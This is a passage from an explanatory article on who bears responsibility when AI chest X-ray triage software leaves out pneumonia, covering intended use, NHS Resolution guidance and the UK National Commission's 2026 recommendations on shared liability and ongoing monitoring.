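It may also be unclear how much of a triage product the Act covers. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine rules with AI. Chest X-ray triage systems often combine the two, and in our patient's case the table of rules failed although the AI worked.

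### Is an omission outside the intended use a defect?

The answer depends on what the supplier offered and what the hospital did with it. Our patient could have waited 18 hours in any of these situations:

| Situation | Best description |
|---|---|
| The supplier sells the software for pneumonia, and it misses most faint cases | Defect, or a limit that the supplier should have disclosed |
| The software covers only pneumothorax and effusion, and the hospital uses it to reorder all its chest X-rays | Foreseeable hazard |
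| The software detects consolidation, and the hospital leaves it out of the priority settings | Deployment error |

Responsibility is hardest to assign in the middle row. A supplier can fairly say that it published the product's two target conditions, supplied evidence for both and never claimed that the product detects pneumonia. The manufacturer of the home heart monitor made the same argument about its users' heart attacks.

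British device regulation gives that argument some support. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, published by the MHRA, says that manufacturers must document evidence for their product's intended use. A manufacturer has less to prove if it defines that use narrowly, which gives it a reason to leave out difficult conditions.

Suppliers have nevertheless accepted that monitoring should cover improper use as well as correct use. techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, asked the MHRA to set expectations for such monitoring. It also complained that unclear liability makes developers and hospitals fearful.

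NHS Resolution expects patients to bring negligence claims against the NHS organisation far more often than against the developer. It lists likely points of dispute, including whether staff used the AI in line with its regulatory approval and whether they disregarded known limitations. A hospital that had read instructions listing only pneumothorax and pleural effusion would struggle to argue that it didn't know the AI wasn't meant to detect pneumonia.

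Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses a legal statement by a group of senior lawyers and judges. Clyde & Co conclude that the Bolam test still applies, so clinicians are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did, and that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care when they use AI. A trust keeps that duty even if it hands the task to a supplier, although it may be able to recover money from the supplier afterwards.

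Recovering compensation costs from the manufacturer could be difficult. NHS Resolution says that a manufacturer may be liable where harm comes from an AI system's failure or malfunction, but software that was never designed to find pneumonia has arguably not failed or malfunctioned when it misses a case. NHS Resolution tells organisations to set out in the contract how they would recover costs. For triage software, a useful clause would list the urgent conditions that the product doesn't cover and require the supplier to give notice before that list changes.

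"Foreseeable hazard" seems the fairest description of the middle case, because pneumonia is common on chest X-rays and moving some patients forward in a queue predictably makes the others wait longer. Calling the omission a defect would hold the supplier to a claim it never made, but the supplier also knows its own label list much better than the hospital does, so the error is not purely local. Each side controls part of the risk, so the supplier should state what the software omits and the hospital should provide another way for patients with those conditions to get an urgent reading.

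### What the UK's National Commission concluded

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It mainly concluded that checking AI once before sale is not enough, and that regulators should require monitoring for as long as a product is in use.

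HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission recommends that manufacturers and healthcare providers share responsibility, with contracts setting out which risk controls each will deliver. The Commission hopes this will stop frontline staff from carrying the whole burden once a product is in use. It also recommends fines for manufacturers that break the law, and more oversight of some of the many AI products that manufacturers currently declare low-risk themselves.

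Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents across all the groups in the Commission's call for evidence thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. Yet Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, told Healthcare Management that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. She welcomed its recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for software errors they had no realistic way to prevent.

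The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Burges Salmon note that accepting them does not immediately change the law. By spring 2027 the MHRA plans to publish a detailed roadmap and consult on new rules for classifying medical software.

Under one of the proposed reforms, the MHRA would judge a product's intended purpose by its functions, design and context of use. If a supplier knows that hospitals use its two-finding product to reorder every chest X-ray, the MHRA could then treat the effect on patients with pneumonia, which is not one of the two findings, as part of what the supplier has to assess.
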